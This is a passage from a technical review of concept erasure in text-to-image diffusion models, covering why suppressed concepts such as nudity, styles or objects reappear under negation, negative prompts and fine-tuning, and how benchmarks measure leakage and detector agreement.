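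Suppose the original shows a grey elephant with brightness 100 on a grey road with brightness 95, and suppression has replaced the elephant with more road. The correction is −5 on the elephant's pixels and 0 on the road. The filter treats the two greys as similar, so it averages their corrections near the edge. With equal numbers of neighbours on each side, the elephant's side becomes 97.2 and the road's side 92.8. This restores 4.4 levels of the original 5-level edge, and a second pass raises that to 4.9. Regraining carries the same risk, because it gives the original's gradients the most weight where they are faint. Pitié and colleagues point out that without regraining's colour term, the original picture would be a solution.

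Repairing only the areas outside the concept would avoid this, and a gate like GLoCE's could mark those areas. But the elephant's shadow and any reflection would also have to be excluded, or the repair would restore them. The original and suppressed images would also have to line up. If suppression has changed the layout early in denoising, the repair would put the original's edges in the wrong places.

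## Why suppressed concepts come back

Copying detail from the original picture to repair an image can bring back a suppressed concept. Concepts also return without this repair, for reasons that range from how the prompt enters the network to what users do with the model after its release.

### Negated words still condition the picture

In a prompt for a room with "no lamp", the word "lamp" still supplies a key and a value to the cross-attention layers, as "elephant" did in the pink elephant prompt. The softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a layer can add more or less of the value for "lamp" but can't subtract it. Negation therefore works only if the text encoder has built it into the tokens' vectors, or if later layers have learned to respond to the combination of "no" and "lamp". Captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so training probably does little to develop either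 ability.

Other words in the prompt can also introduce the unwanted object. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models reliably leave bread out of a room but often draw it when asked for "a bakery without bread". They attribute this to bakeries and bread appearing together in training data, which makes the embedding of "bakery" partly encode bread. Deleting the negated word worked well for the implausible objects in Huang and colleagues' templates, but it may not be enough when another word in the prompt implies the object.

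Park and colleagues correct the text embedding before it reaches the denoiser. For "a shoe without laces", a language model writes one set of prompts about tied shoelaces and another about slip-on shoes. The method, DeRO, finds the main direction of each set. With P_b for the projection onto the unwanted direction and P_s for the projection onto the wanted one, it replaces the embedding x with

(I − P_b)P_s x + P_s(I − P_b)x

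The left-hand part has no component along the unwanted direction, but the right-hand part, which is meant to restore the style, can reintroduce one. This happens because shoes with and without laces have much in common, so the wanted and unwanted directions overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, and x has components of 0.9 along the wanted direction and 0.8 along the unwanted one, the new embedding still has a component of 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.25 along the unwanted direction.

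On a score based on questions about the picture, where 1 is best, DeRO improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.460 to 0.595 and FLUX.1 from 0.661 to 0.842. These gains support the view that much of the problem lies in the text embedding, though many pictures were still wrong.

### Negative prompts change only the sampling path

A negative prompt takes the unwanted word out of the main prompt and uses it in classifier-free guidance. Let ε_p and ε_∅ be the noise predictions with the user's prompt and with an empty prompt, and let g be the guidance scale. Ordinary guidance uses

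ε_∅ + g(ε_p − ε_∅)

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in both places. With ε_n for its prediction, the formula becomes

ε_n + g(ε_p − ε_n)

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, is a modified form of negative prompting that steers sampling away from unsafe content.

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correction vanishes when the predictions ε_p and ε_n are equal. The formula moves the prediction away from ε_n by g times the difference between ε_p and ε_n. If there is no difference, the sampler uses ε_n, the prediction for the suppressed concept itself. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. It depends on the predictions rather than the wording, so it can happen with a prompt that never names the concept. Adversarial prompts, designed to bring out a suppressed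 concept, gave a smaller difference between the two predictions than ordinary prompts did throughout denoising.

A one-dimensional example shows how the correction behaves, with larger values meaning more of the concept. The empty prompt gives 0, the negative prompt gives 1, and g is 7.5. The last column uses the formula from TraSCE, Jain and colleagues' method.

| User's prompt | Ordinary guidance | Negative prompt | TraSCE formula |
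|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | −2.75 | −3.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −6.5 | −7.5 |

When the user's prompt brings out the concept more strongly than the negative prompt does, the correction strengthens the concept. A prompt whose own prediction is 1.2 ends up at 2.5, which is still less than ordinary guidance would give. A harmless prompt at 0 is pushed furthest from the concept, although it has nothing to suppress.

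TraSCE keeps the empty prompt as the starting point:

ε_∅ + g(ε_p − ε_n)

If ε_p and ε_n coincide, the sampler now falls back on the empty prompt instead of the suppressed concept. This alone doesn't solve the case of 1.2, which becomes 1.5. TraSCE therefore also adjusts the noisy picture at each step, moving it in the direction that increases

exp(−δ²/2σ²)

where δ is the size of the difference between ε_p and ε_n, and σ is a fixed width. This makes the two predictions more alike, so it deliberately causes the collapse that now leads to the empty prompt. The size of the adjustment is proportional to δ·exp(−δ²/2σ²), which is about 450 times smaller at δ = 4σ than at δ = σ. Prompts far from the concept are therefore hardly affected by this step. Jain and colleagues report much stronger suppression of nudity and violence with little loss of general image quality. When the fallback takes over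 completely, however, the picture no longer has much to do with the prompt.

Negative prompts don't combine well with concept erasure. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adding sampling-time safety methods to a model that had already undergone erasure improved suppression of violence only marginally and made suppression of nudity worse. A possible reason is that erasure makes the concept's name behave like the empty prompt. In that case, ε_n equals ε_∅ and the guidance formula reduces to ordinary guidance, which does not suppress a paraphrase that still brings out the concept. The paper gives a similar explanation, that these models ignore explicit negative prompts but still respond to other embeddings related to the concept. Replacing the written negative prompt with such an embedding made the safety methods more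 effective.

### The denoiser can still draw the concept

Many weight edits break the link between the text and the image but leave most of the denoiser unchanged. UCE and RECE, for example, edit the key and value projections of the cross-attention layers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that these projections hold 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. The self-attention layers, which spread visual features across the image, receive no text directly.

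Suppressing the concept "car", for example, hardly changes how the network responds to the old keys and values for "car" or to a half-finished picture of a car.

The parameter counts don't prove this, because a concept could depend entirely on a small part of the network. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues provide more direct evidence from ten objects and three artistic styles in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). They ran the original model for the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and let an edited model finish the picture. With UCE, a classifier recognised the suppressed concept in 62.1% of the finished pictures, compared with 4.4% when the edited model started from noise and 78.0% when the original model made the whole picture.

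The half-finished picture supplies part of the concept, but that can't fully explain the result. When Lu and colleagues instead used gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept, the model completed the concept in only 3.2% of cases. That model also became worse at drawing unrelated things, so general damage may partly explain the low rate.

Deng and colleagues respond by editing self-attention as well. If v is a direction of length 1 associated with the concept, their edit divides the component of the layer's input along v by 1 + κ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. With κ = 4, a fifth of that component remains. They then fine-tune the network to reduce what the linear edit missed.

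CASE, a method from Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, takes its directions from activations after attention instead of from text embeddings. These activations depend on the picture as it forms, so they differ between layers and denoising steps. For each concept, Moon and colleagues run six short prompts from ten noise samples, record the output of every cross-attention layer over ten steps, and average it over the picture. In each layer, P_F projects onto the main directions for the suppressed concept, and P_R onto those for concepts to keep. CASE multiplies the key and value matrices by

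E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

Multiplying every value by E has the intended effect on the activations, because a layer's output is a weighted sum of values and so is also multiplied by E. This argument doesn't apply to the keys, which affect only the weights in that sum.

CASE therefore uses information from inside the denoiser but still makes its edit on the text route. Its protection of other concepts can also cause leakage. Suppose the direction to suppress and the direction to keep have a cosine similarity of 0.6. E leaves the kept direction unchanged but also leaves 0.6² = 36% of the suppressed direction.

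### The match covers only the prompts used to fit it

*Unlearn in Context* (2026) lists attributes, actions, accompanying objects, backgrounds and paraphrases among the contexts in which a concept occurs. A small set of prompts can't cover them all. In the paper's tests, a diffusion model still drew the concept with high probability after the researchers added noise to the text embedding. Many nearby embeddings can therefore lead to the same concept, and an edit fitted to one may not cover the rest. Training on more varied prompts suppressed the concept more effectively and preserved other concepts better.

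Moon and colleagues compared how well text embeddings and activations generalise. They used the same six prompts to find the main directions in each type of representation, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept along those directions. On new prompts with more varied wording, the activation-based classifier recognised about five times as many cases as the embedding-based one. Recall alone doesn't show how often a classifier flags harmless prompts, and recognising a concept is easier than removing it.

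Their image tests used 10,000 varied prompts for each suppressed concept. The table shows how often a detector found the concept, followed by a score for how well similar concepts were preserved.

| Category | Original model | UCE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 65.5%, 0.636 | 37.2%, 0.140 | 20.7%, 0.601 |
| Fictional characters | 85.5%, 0.663 | 1.1%, 0.482 | 7.7%, 0.598 |
| Celebrities | 68.5%, 0.621 | 0.2%, 0.474 | 10.2%, 0.607 |
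| Nudity | 37.7%, 0.609 | 19.6%, 0.571 | 1.6%, 0.402 |

UCE suppressed celebrities and characters almost completely, but styles still appeared at more than half their original rate. This is probably because a celebrity is hard to request without using their name, while a style can be requested with the title of a painting. After concept ablation, for example, "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style.

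CASE did better than UCE on styles but leaked more on characters and celebrities, so using activations did not always help. CASE suppressed nudity most thoroughly, but preservation also fell most in that category, the only one for which Moon and colleagues gave it no concepts to keep. Both results fit the calculation with overlapping directions, although nudity differs from the other categories in many other ways.

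Colour transfer has a similar problem. A map fitted to one picture may be applied to another with colours the first lacked, like the value 10 in the four-number example. A smooth map at least treats similar shades similarly, but two descriptions of the same object can have very different embeddings, so it is harder to predict where suppression will fail.

### Further training can restore the concept

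Fine-tuning can bring back a suppressed concept even when none of the new training pictures show it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the models. In one test they suppressed 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of others. In another they suppressed cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows how often automated classifiers recognised the suppressed concepts before and after fine-tuning, for five of the methods.

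| Method | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this "concept resurgence". Sometimes the concept returned when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane. UCE also showed this effect in at least one of the object tests, despite its low rates in the table. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, likewise found that fine-tuning with general or unrelated prompts revives suppressed concepts.

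The fine-tuning pictures in the table were only loosely unrelated to the suppressed concepts, since they came from the same category. Li and colleagues tested a more distant subject by suppressing guns and then teaching each model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. With DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject, the rate of gun pictures rose from 2% to 24% for ESD and from 8% to 10% for UCE. With LoRA, which trains small sets of added weights, the rate reached only 6% for ESD and again 10% for UCE. The reported rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test pictures, so UCE's increase may amount to a single picture.

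Li and colleagues propose leaving 30 attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) unchanged during erasure, chosen because they change little in ordinary fine-tuning. After DreamBooth, the gun rate rose from 0% to 34% without this protection, but only to 6% with it. However, protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave 4%. The chosen heads did clearly better on only one of the three leakage measures, so the experiment is stronger evidence for restricting the edit than for choosing the heads this way.

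Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared 11 methods after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. In the main test, which retrained the whole denoising network on everyday photographs, RECE and UCE were the most stable. AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training, and Forget-Me-Not were the least stable. If Δ is the change in harmful output, the robustness score is

1/(1 + exp(Δ))

A score of 0.5 therefore means no change. ESD's score of 0.684 would mean that fine-tuning made the model safer, which doesn't fit the widespread safety failures that Alam and colleagues describe. The ranking is more useful than the size of the scores.

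Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a linear diffusion model. They prove that fine-tuning changes the weights in the erased directions whenever its gradients overlap with those directions at all. The simplest case has one direction, a noisy value xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε and a single weight w, so the predicted noise is wxₜ. Erasure sets w to 0. At that point the derivative of the average squared error is −2bₜ, so training raises w whatever the pictures show. For values centred on zero, w settles at

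bₜ/(aₜ²v + bₜ²)

where v is the variance of the fine-tuning pictures along this direction. If v is zero, w becomes 1/bₜ, and the model removes everything along the direction as noise. The weight has come back, but the concept has not. If the new pictures vary as much along the direction as the original training pictures did, w returns to its old value. Fine-tuning on other celebrities may revive a suppressed one for this reason, since faces share many features. The linear model doesn't explain so easily why photographs of a dog would revive guns.

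A shallow edit could also be easy to undo. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments on networks trained on logical clauses, not images. Erasure often left the weights close to their original values, and later training on unrelated clauses moved them almost entirely along the line of the erasure edit. Whether the weights of image generators move the same way has yet to be tested.

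Neither this cause nor the denoiser's remaining ability to draw the concept has an equivalent in colour transfer, which changes a finished picture and leaves no trained network that could produce or relearn the old colours.

### Models that avoid a concept and models that have lost it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept when it is prompted for, but the model retains the information needed to generate it. In removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely under any input, so the model generates something close to it instead.

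They tested the distinction by trying to bring the concepts back. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. "Optimised input" means a text embedding adjusted to produce the concept, "completion" means starting from the original model's tenth step, and "added noise" means adding extra randomness during sampling and keeping the best of several attempts. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights the opposite way. STEREO searches for inputs that revive the concept and trains against them.

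| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
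| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and gradient ascent fit the two descriptions well, but other methods fall between them, and Lu and colleagues write that the dichotomy "is not absolute". STEREO resisted the optimised input, but its completion rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran for ten steps instead of five. Task Vector also resisted the optimised input, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture, it filled the gap with content almost as close to the concept as ESD-x's. The methods that resisted best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so they may have resisted partly because they made the model worse at generating everything.

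The distinction between avoidance and removal also fails to predict which models recover suppressed concepts after fine-tuning. UCE looks like the clearest case of avoidance, but it was among the most stable methods in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues and by Alam and colleagues. STEREO looks closer to removal, yet it ranked well below UCE in Alam and colleagues' main test. These studies used different concepts, but a single scale from avoidance to removal would still be hard to reconcile with both results.

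The methods rank differently when the model is deliberately retrained on the suppressed concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test in which Van Gogh's style was suppressed and added weights were then trained on his pictures. After 100 steps, the style was absent from at most 18.5% of test pictures for UCE, ESD and two other methods, but from 72.5% for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn was one of the least stable methods in Alam and colleagues' test. Quick recovery doesn't prove that the model had kept the style, because retraining could have reintroduced it. Running the same test on a model originally trained without any Van Gogh pictures would show how much of the speed comes from what remained of the style after suppression.

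## Measuring leakage in generated images

The most direct way to find out how often a suppressed concept comes back is to generate many pictures and count the ones that contain it. The result is a leak rate: the share of pictures, for a stated distribution of prompts and a stated sampler, in which a stated detector finds the concept. If π is the distribution of prompts, and P(D|c) is the probability that detector D flags a picture made from prompt c, the leak rate is

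L = average of P(D|c) over prompts c drawn from π

In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) measured leak rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model for which versions edited by several suppression methods are public. Zhu used these rates to check another quantity, the least-action barrier, which estimates how hard one has to push the model before it produces the concept. For nudity, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures for each method from four explicit prompts, such as "a naked woman", with 25 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, flagged every picture in which it found one with a confidence of at least 0.5.

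### From a count to a rate

A sample of 1,500 pictures gives only an estimate of the rate, so Zhu reports a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. If the detector flags k of N pictures, the lower end is the rate at which k or more hits would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer hits would have a 2.5% probability. The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when there are few hits. For UCE, the detector flagged 16.4% of the pictures, giving an interval of 14.6% to 18.4%.

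With no hits at all, the upper end is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.025

For N = 1,500, this gives 0.25%. Someone who needs only an upper limit can put 0.05 on the right-hand side instead, which gives about 3/N (the "rule of three"), or 0.2%. In Zhu's test, the detector found no golf balls in 1,500 pictures from a model edited with RECE.

An upper limit of 0.2% on the leakage rate still allows up to 2,000 pictures of the concept per million. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a sample of 1,500 pictures would include no pictures of the concept 22% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million pictures without the concept appearing in any of them.

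The interval also covers only random variation between pictures generated from the chosen prompts. Zhu's nudity test used four prompts, and other explicit prompts may leak more or less. Suppose the leak rate varies between explicit prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over four randomly chosen prompts then has a standard error of 5 points, however many pictures each prompt produces. That is much larger than the 2 points on either side of UCE's rate. To support a general claim about explicit prompts, a tester would therefore do better to add prompts than pictures.

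### Nudity under explicit and milder prompts

Zhu repeated the test with 931 prompts from I2P, a standard benchmark whose prompts tend to produce sexual pictures without openly asking for them.

| Method | Explicit prompts | 95% interval | I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 86.5% to 89.8% | 19.7% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 83.7% to 87.3% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 14.6% to 18.4% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 8.3% to 11.4% | 1.9% |
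| RECE | 1.4% | 0.9% to 2.1% | 1.4% |

SLD, which only steers sampling, made almost no difference under explicit prompts, changing the rate by less than 3 points from that of the unmodified model. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference, although Zhu calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable. Their intervals overlap, but that can happen even when there is a real difference. Zhu ran SLD at a single strength, so a stronger setting might do better.

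SLD's rate on I2P is only 14.1%, so a tester who used that benchmark alone might think the method worked fairly well. Zhu attributes the sixfold difference between explicit prompts and I2P to SLD's dependence on the kind of prompt. But most of the difference comes from the prompts, because the unmodified model's rate also falls, from 88.2% to 19.7%. Relative to that model, SLD left 97% of the nudity under explicit prompts and 72% on I2P.

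A leak rate is hard to interpret without the unmodified model's rate on the same prompts. UCE looks worse when its rate is compared with that baseline. Zhu describes the weight-editing methods as stable across the two sets of prompts, but UCE left 19% of the original nudity under explicit prompts and 50% on I2P.

For objects, Zhu counted a picture as a leak if the suppressed object's label was among an image classifier's top five guesses. After suppression with UCE, the leak rates were 85.9% for churches, 76.7% for garbage trucks and 21.4% for parachutes. With RECE, they were 7.0%, 1.3% and 1.3%. The UCE rates are far above the 4.4% that Lu and colleagues measured with ordinary prompts. The two studies used different concepts and classifiers, and may have set up the edit differently, so leak rates from different papers may not be comparable.

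### Detectors that disagree

Zhu also ran a second detector on the same pictures made from explicit prompts. This detector judges each picture as a whole instead of looking for body parts.

| Method | NudeNet | Whole-picture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 44.3% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Both detectors rank the methods in the same order, but their rates differ. UCE removed about four fifths of the nudity by NudeNet's count, but just over half by the other detector's. A third detector, based on CLIP, flagged 29% to 99% of pictures in cases where NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18%. It also put RECE lowest, followed by ESD, UCE and the unmodified model, although Zhu gives no position for SLD. The order is less reliable when rates are close. On I2P, NudeNet found less nudity with RECE than with ESD (1.4% against 1.9%), while the whole-picture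 classifier found slightly more (4.3% against 3.9%).

The detectors also disagreed about individual pictures. Zhu measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pictures on which two detectors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a picture. Kappa was at most 0.21. To see how low that is, suppose one detector flags 16% of pictures and another flags 20%. They would agree on 70.4% by chance, and a kappa of 0.21 raises this to 76.6%. That sounds respectable, but most of the agreement concerns pictures that neither flags. Only 6.3% of pictures are flagged by both, so the second detector confirms fewer than two in five of the first one's hits.

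If the detector's error rates are known, a tester can correct the leak rate for them. The sensitivity is the share of pictures with the concept that the detector flags, and the specificity is the share without it that the detector leaves unflagged. The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the true rate as

(flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Zhu tried plausible but unmeasured sensitivities from 0.90 to 0.98 and specificities from 0.95 to 0.99. Correcting for these error rates changed UCE's leak rate from 16.4% to between 12.3% and 17.3%, and RECE's from 1.4% to between 0% and 0.45%. With a specificity of 0.99, a detector would raise 15 false alarms in 1,500 pictures without nudity, and NudeNet flagged only about 21 for RECE. Zhu's statement that RECE leaks at a rate of at least 0.9% is therefore about flagged pictures. Most or all of them could be false alarms, so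 somebody has to look at the pictures when rates are this low.

The correction assumes that the detector makes the same errors for every method. This is doubtful because suppression can leave fragments that ordinary pictures don't contain. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) revived suppressed concepts by changing activations, and some of the pictures that counted as hits showed only the concept's textures or parts.

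Detectors agree more on common objects than on nudity. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha and three colleagues checked pictures of everyday objects with four detectors, and for each suppression method the four leak rates were within about 3 points of one another. Nudity is harder partly because there is no agreed definition of it, so two detectors can both work as intended and still give different answers.

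### Paired prompts for negation

An extra complication in measuring how well a generator follows negation is that the unwanted content may be absent for unrelated reasons. A model that never draws streetlights in villages will pass a test with the prompt "no streetlights in the village" even if the word "no" has no effect on its output.

T2I-NSI, a benchmark by Gautam and colleagues, deals with this by pairing every negated prompt with a positive one. Where possible, the generator makes both pictures from the same starting noise. If R⁺ is the strength with which detectors find the concept after the positive prompt, and R⁻ the strength after the negated one, the score is

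R⁺ − R⁻

A concept with a strength of 0.9 in the positive picture and 0.1 in the other scores 0.8. A concept that always appears, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.9, scores 0, as does one the model can't draw, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.1. Without the positive picture, a concept the model can't draw would count as successfully suppressed. Because these two failures get the same score, Gautam and colleagues also report both strengths and sort the pairs into classes.

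The full benchmark has 759,869 pairs covering 5,082 kinds of object. Each strength is the median from three detectors, which are CLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions, and an object detector that accepts written descriptions. Such models often misread negation, so the queries are always positive, such as "a lit lamp" for "an unlit lamp".

The table gives the average score and the share of pairs in which the concept was clearly present in both pictures. A perfect generator would score 1.

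| Generator | Access | Score | Clearly present in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | closed | 0.093 | 11.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | closed | 0.090 | 7.7% |
| FLUX.2 (klein-9B) | open | 0.038 | 15.5% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | open | 0.031 | 13.0% |
| Midjourney v7 | closed | 0.027 | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | open | 0.020 | 16.9% |

The closed generators were tested on a smaller set of prompts written by a different language model, and Midjourney had only 228 pairs, all with negations such as "no" and "not". On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027, so the difference in prompts does not explain the gap between them. Midjourney was no better than the open models.

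All these scores are low partly because the benchmark takes the median of its three detectors. For example, if CLIP, the question-answering model and the object detector give 0.61, 0.95 and 0.75 for the positive picture, and 0.60, 0.05 and 0.74 for the negated one, the question-answering score drops by 0.90 but the median falls only from 0.75 to 0.60. Similar cases are probably common, since the other two detectors' scores hardly changed on average with negation.

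Human raters give a better idea of how much leakage there is. They judged that the generator drew the concept when asked and suppressed it when told to in 6.2% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the detectors. They also found the concept clearly present in both pictures far more often than the detectors did. Agreement between raters and detectors on the class of each pair was very poor, with a kappa of 0.09. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing generators on the same prompts than for estimating how often any of them fails.

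Gautam and colleagues emphasise that generators almost never do the reverse of what the prompt asks, drawing the concept only when it is negated. The detectors found five such cases in about 456,000, and people found three in 600. These counts depend on a strict definition, which requires the concept to have a strength of at most 0.3 in the picture whose prompt asks for it and at least 0.7 in the picture whose prompt negates it. In 4.2% to 8.3% of pairs, the concept was stronger by more than 0.1 in the picture whose prompt negated it.

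### Checking that the object is there

When a prompt negates a property, an image can also pass by accident because the object is missing. A picture with no bench contains no wooden bench, but it is a poor response to "a non-wooden bench". In NegT2IBench, Elfatairy and colleagues therefore require every object named in the prompt to be present before they check the property. An object detector finds the bench, a second program outlines it, and a classifier compares the outlined area with the possible materials. For relations such as "in front of", another model estimates depth.

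The benchmark's 4,800 prompts cover colour, material and four kinds of spatial or size relation, with up to two positive and two negated statements in each. Prompts with the same number of statements name the same number of objects, which separates the effect of negation from the effect of a longer prompt. Elfatairy and colleagues generated 211,200 pictures with eleven models. The table shows how often six of the models produced a correct picture for a prompt with one statement.

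| Model | Positive statement | Negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 115.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 110.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 105.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 80.2% |

The sum of the two rates is a rough test of whether a model responds to negation at all. If a model drew the same pictures for "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", each picture could satisfy only one of the prompts, so the rates would add up to at most 100%. The sum is clearly above 100% for FLUX.2-dev and barely above it for FLUX.2-klein-9B. A sum below 100% is harder to interpret, because pictures that lack a required object satisfy neither prompt.

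Colour had the largest drop of any category, from 85.0% for positive prompts to 31.3% for negated ones. Missing objects can't explain much of this, since at least 85% of the pictures for positive colour prompts had the right objects. By subtraction, the forbidden colour must appear in more than half of the pictures for negated prompts. If a model ignored the phrase "non-red" and painted cups in ten colours equally often, only 10% would be red. Naming a colour therefore seems to make it more likely to appear, even when the prompt forbids it. The true baseline is probably above 10%, because many objects have a usual colour, but the benchmark can't measure it without prompts that leave the colour out. The scoring also counts borderline colours as present, which raises scores for positive prompts and lowers them for negated ones.

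In 41.5% of the failed statements across all prompts, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. Negated statements did better than positive ones only in the depth category, at 44.0% against 41.7%. Over half of the successful negated depth statements passed only because the program could not determine which object was in front, which counts as a success for a "not in front of" prompt.

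To check the scoring, three people labelled each of 600 pictures. The program's labels agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.66 between one person and the majority of the other two. Elfatairy and colleagues had adjusted some thresholds on 140 of these pictures, so the 0.72 may be slightly too high. It is still far better than the agreement in T2I-NSI, which suggests that checking each requirement separately works better than averaging general detectors.

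Eight vision-language models were also tested as judges. All eight agreed less well with people when the question was "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?", with kappa falling by 0.01 to 0.19.

The two benchmarks rank models differently. FLUX.2-klein-9B ranks ahead of versions of Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on T2I-NSI, but last of the three on NegT2IBench prompts with one negated statement, at 29.0% against 35.2% and 47.5%. The benchmarks test different versions of Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and use different prompts and scoring, so neither ranking is a general measure of how well a model handles negation.

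### Descriptions, neighbours and attributes

A low leak rate on prompts that name a concept is weak evidence of a low rate on prompts that describe it. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested this in *EMMA* with 206 concepts, from household objects to company logos. For each one, ChatGPT wrote descriptions that avoid the name, such as "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. They also checked whether the model could still draw other concepts, some chosen at random and some because they resemble the suppressed one. The table gives their results for 79 kinds of object, with suppression scores converted into leak rates.

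| Method | Leak rate, concept named | Leak rate, long description | Random other objects drawn | Similar objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Concept ablation | 83.5% | 78.8% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE seems to suppress an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but the object appears in 29.5% of pictures when the prompt only describes it. ESD, UCE and MACE damaged objects similar to the suppressed one (as a motorbike is to a bicycle) more than random objects, so a test on random objects would mostly miss the damage. Concept ablation hardly suppressed anything here, but it removed about 97% of objects in the tests by Bui and colleagues, so the settings may have been unsuitable.

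For other kinds of concept, leakage rates need to be compared with the unmodified model's results. After suppression with UCE, descriptions of a celebrity produced a recognisable likeness in only 0.3% of cases, but the unmodified model produced one in only 4.0% of cases with short descriptions and 7.5% with long ones. For unsafe content, the unmodified model's rate was high enough to be informative. With long descriptions, MACE reduced it only from 39.4% to 34.5%.

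Saha and colleagues' benchmark combines the same 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials, in prompts such as "small red wooden car". Averaged over all prompts that should have been suppressed, the six methods tested leaked in 23% to 35% of pictures, compared with about 92% for the original model. The methods drew other concepts correctly in only 53% to 68% of cases, while the original model did so in about 92%. UCE did best on preservation at around 67%, well below the 93% for random objects in EMMA. Preservation scores evidently depend on the choice of prompts as much as leak rates do.

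Suppressing a broad category often failed to suppress its members. After "vehicle" was suppressed, for example, a prompt for a car could still produce one. In six categories, such prompts succeeded in more than 80% of cases. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the developer meant to suppress, so a test should list the members that must be suppressed.

Properties of the suppressed object can also move to something else in the picture. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, a model with "couch" suppressed was asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, and the plant turned blue. They call this attribute leakage, and with every method they found it more often after suppression than before. A detector that checks only for couches would count the picture as a success.

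### Low leakage with ruined images

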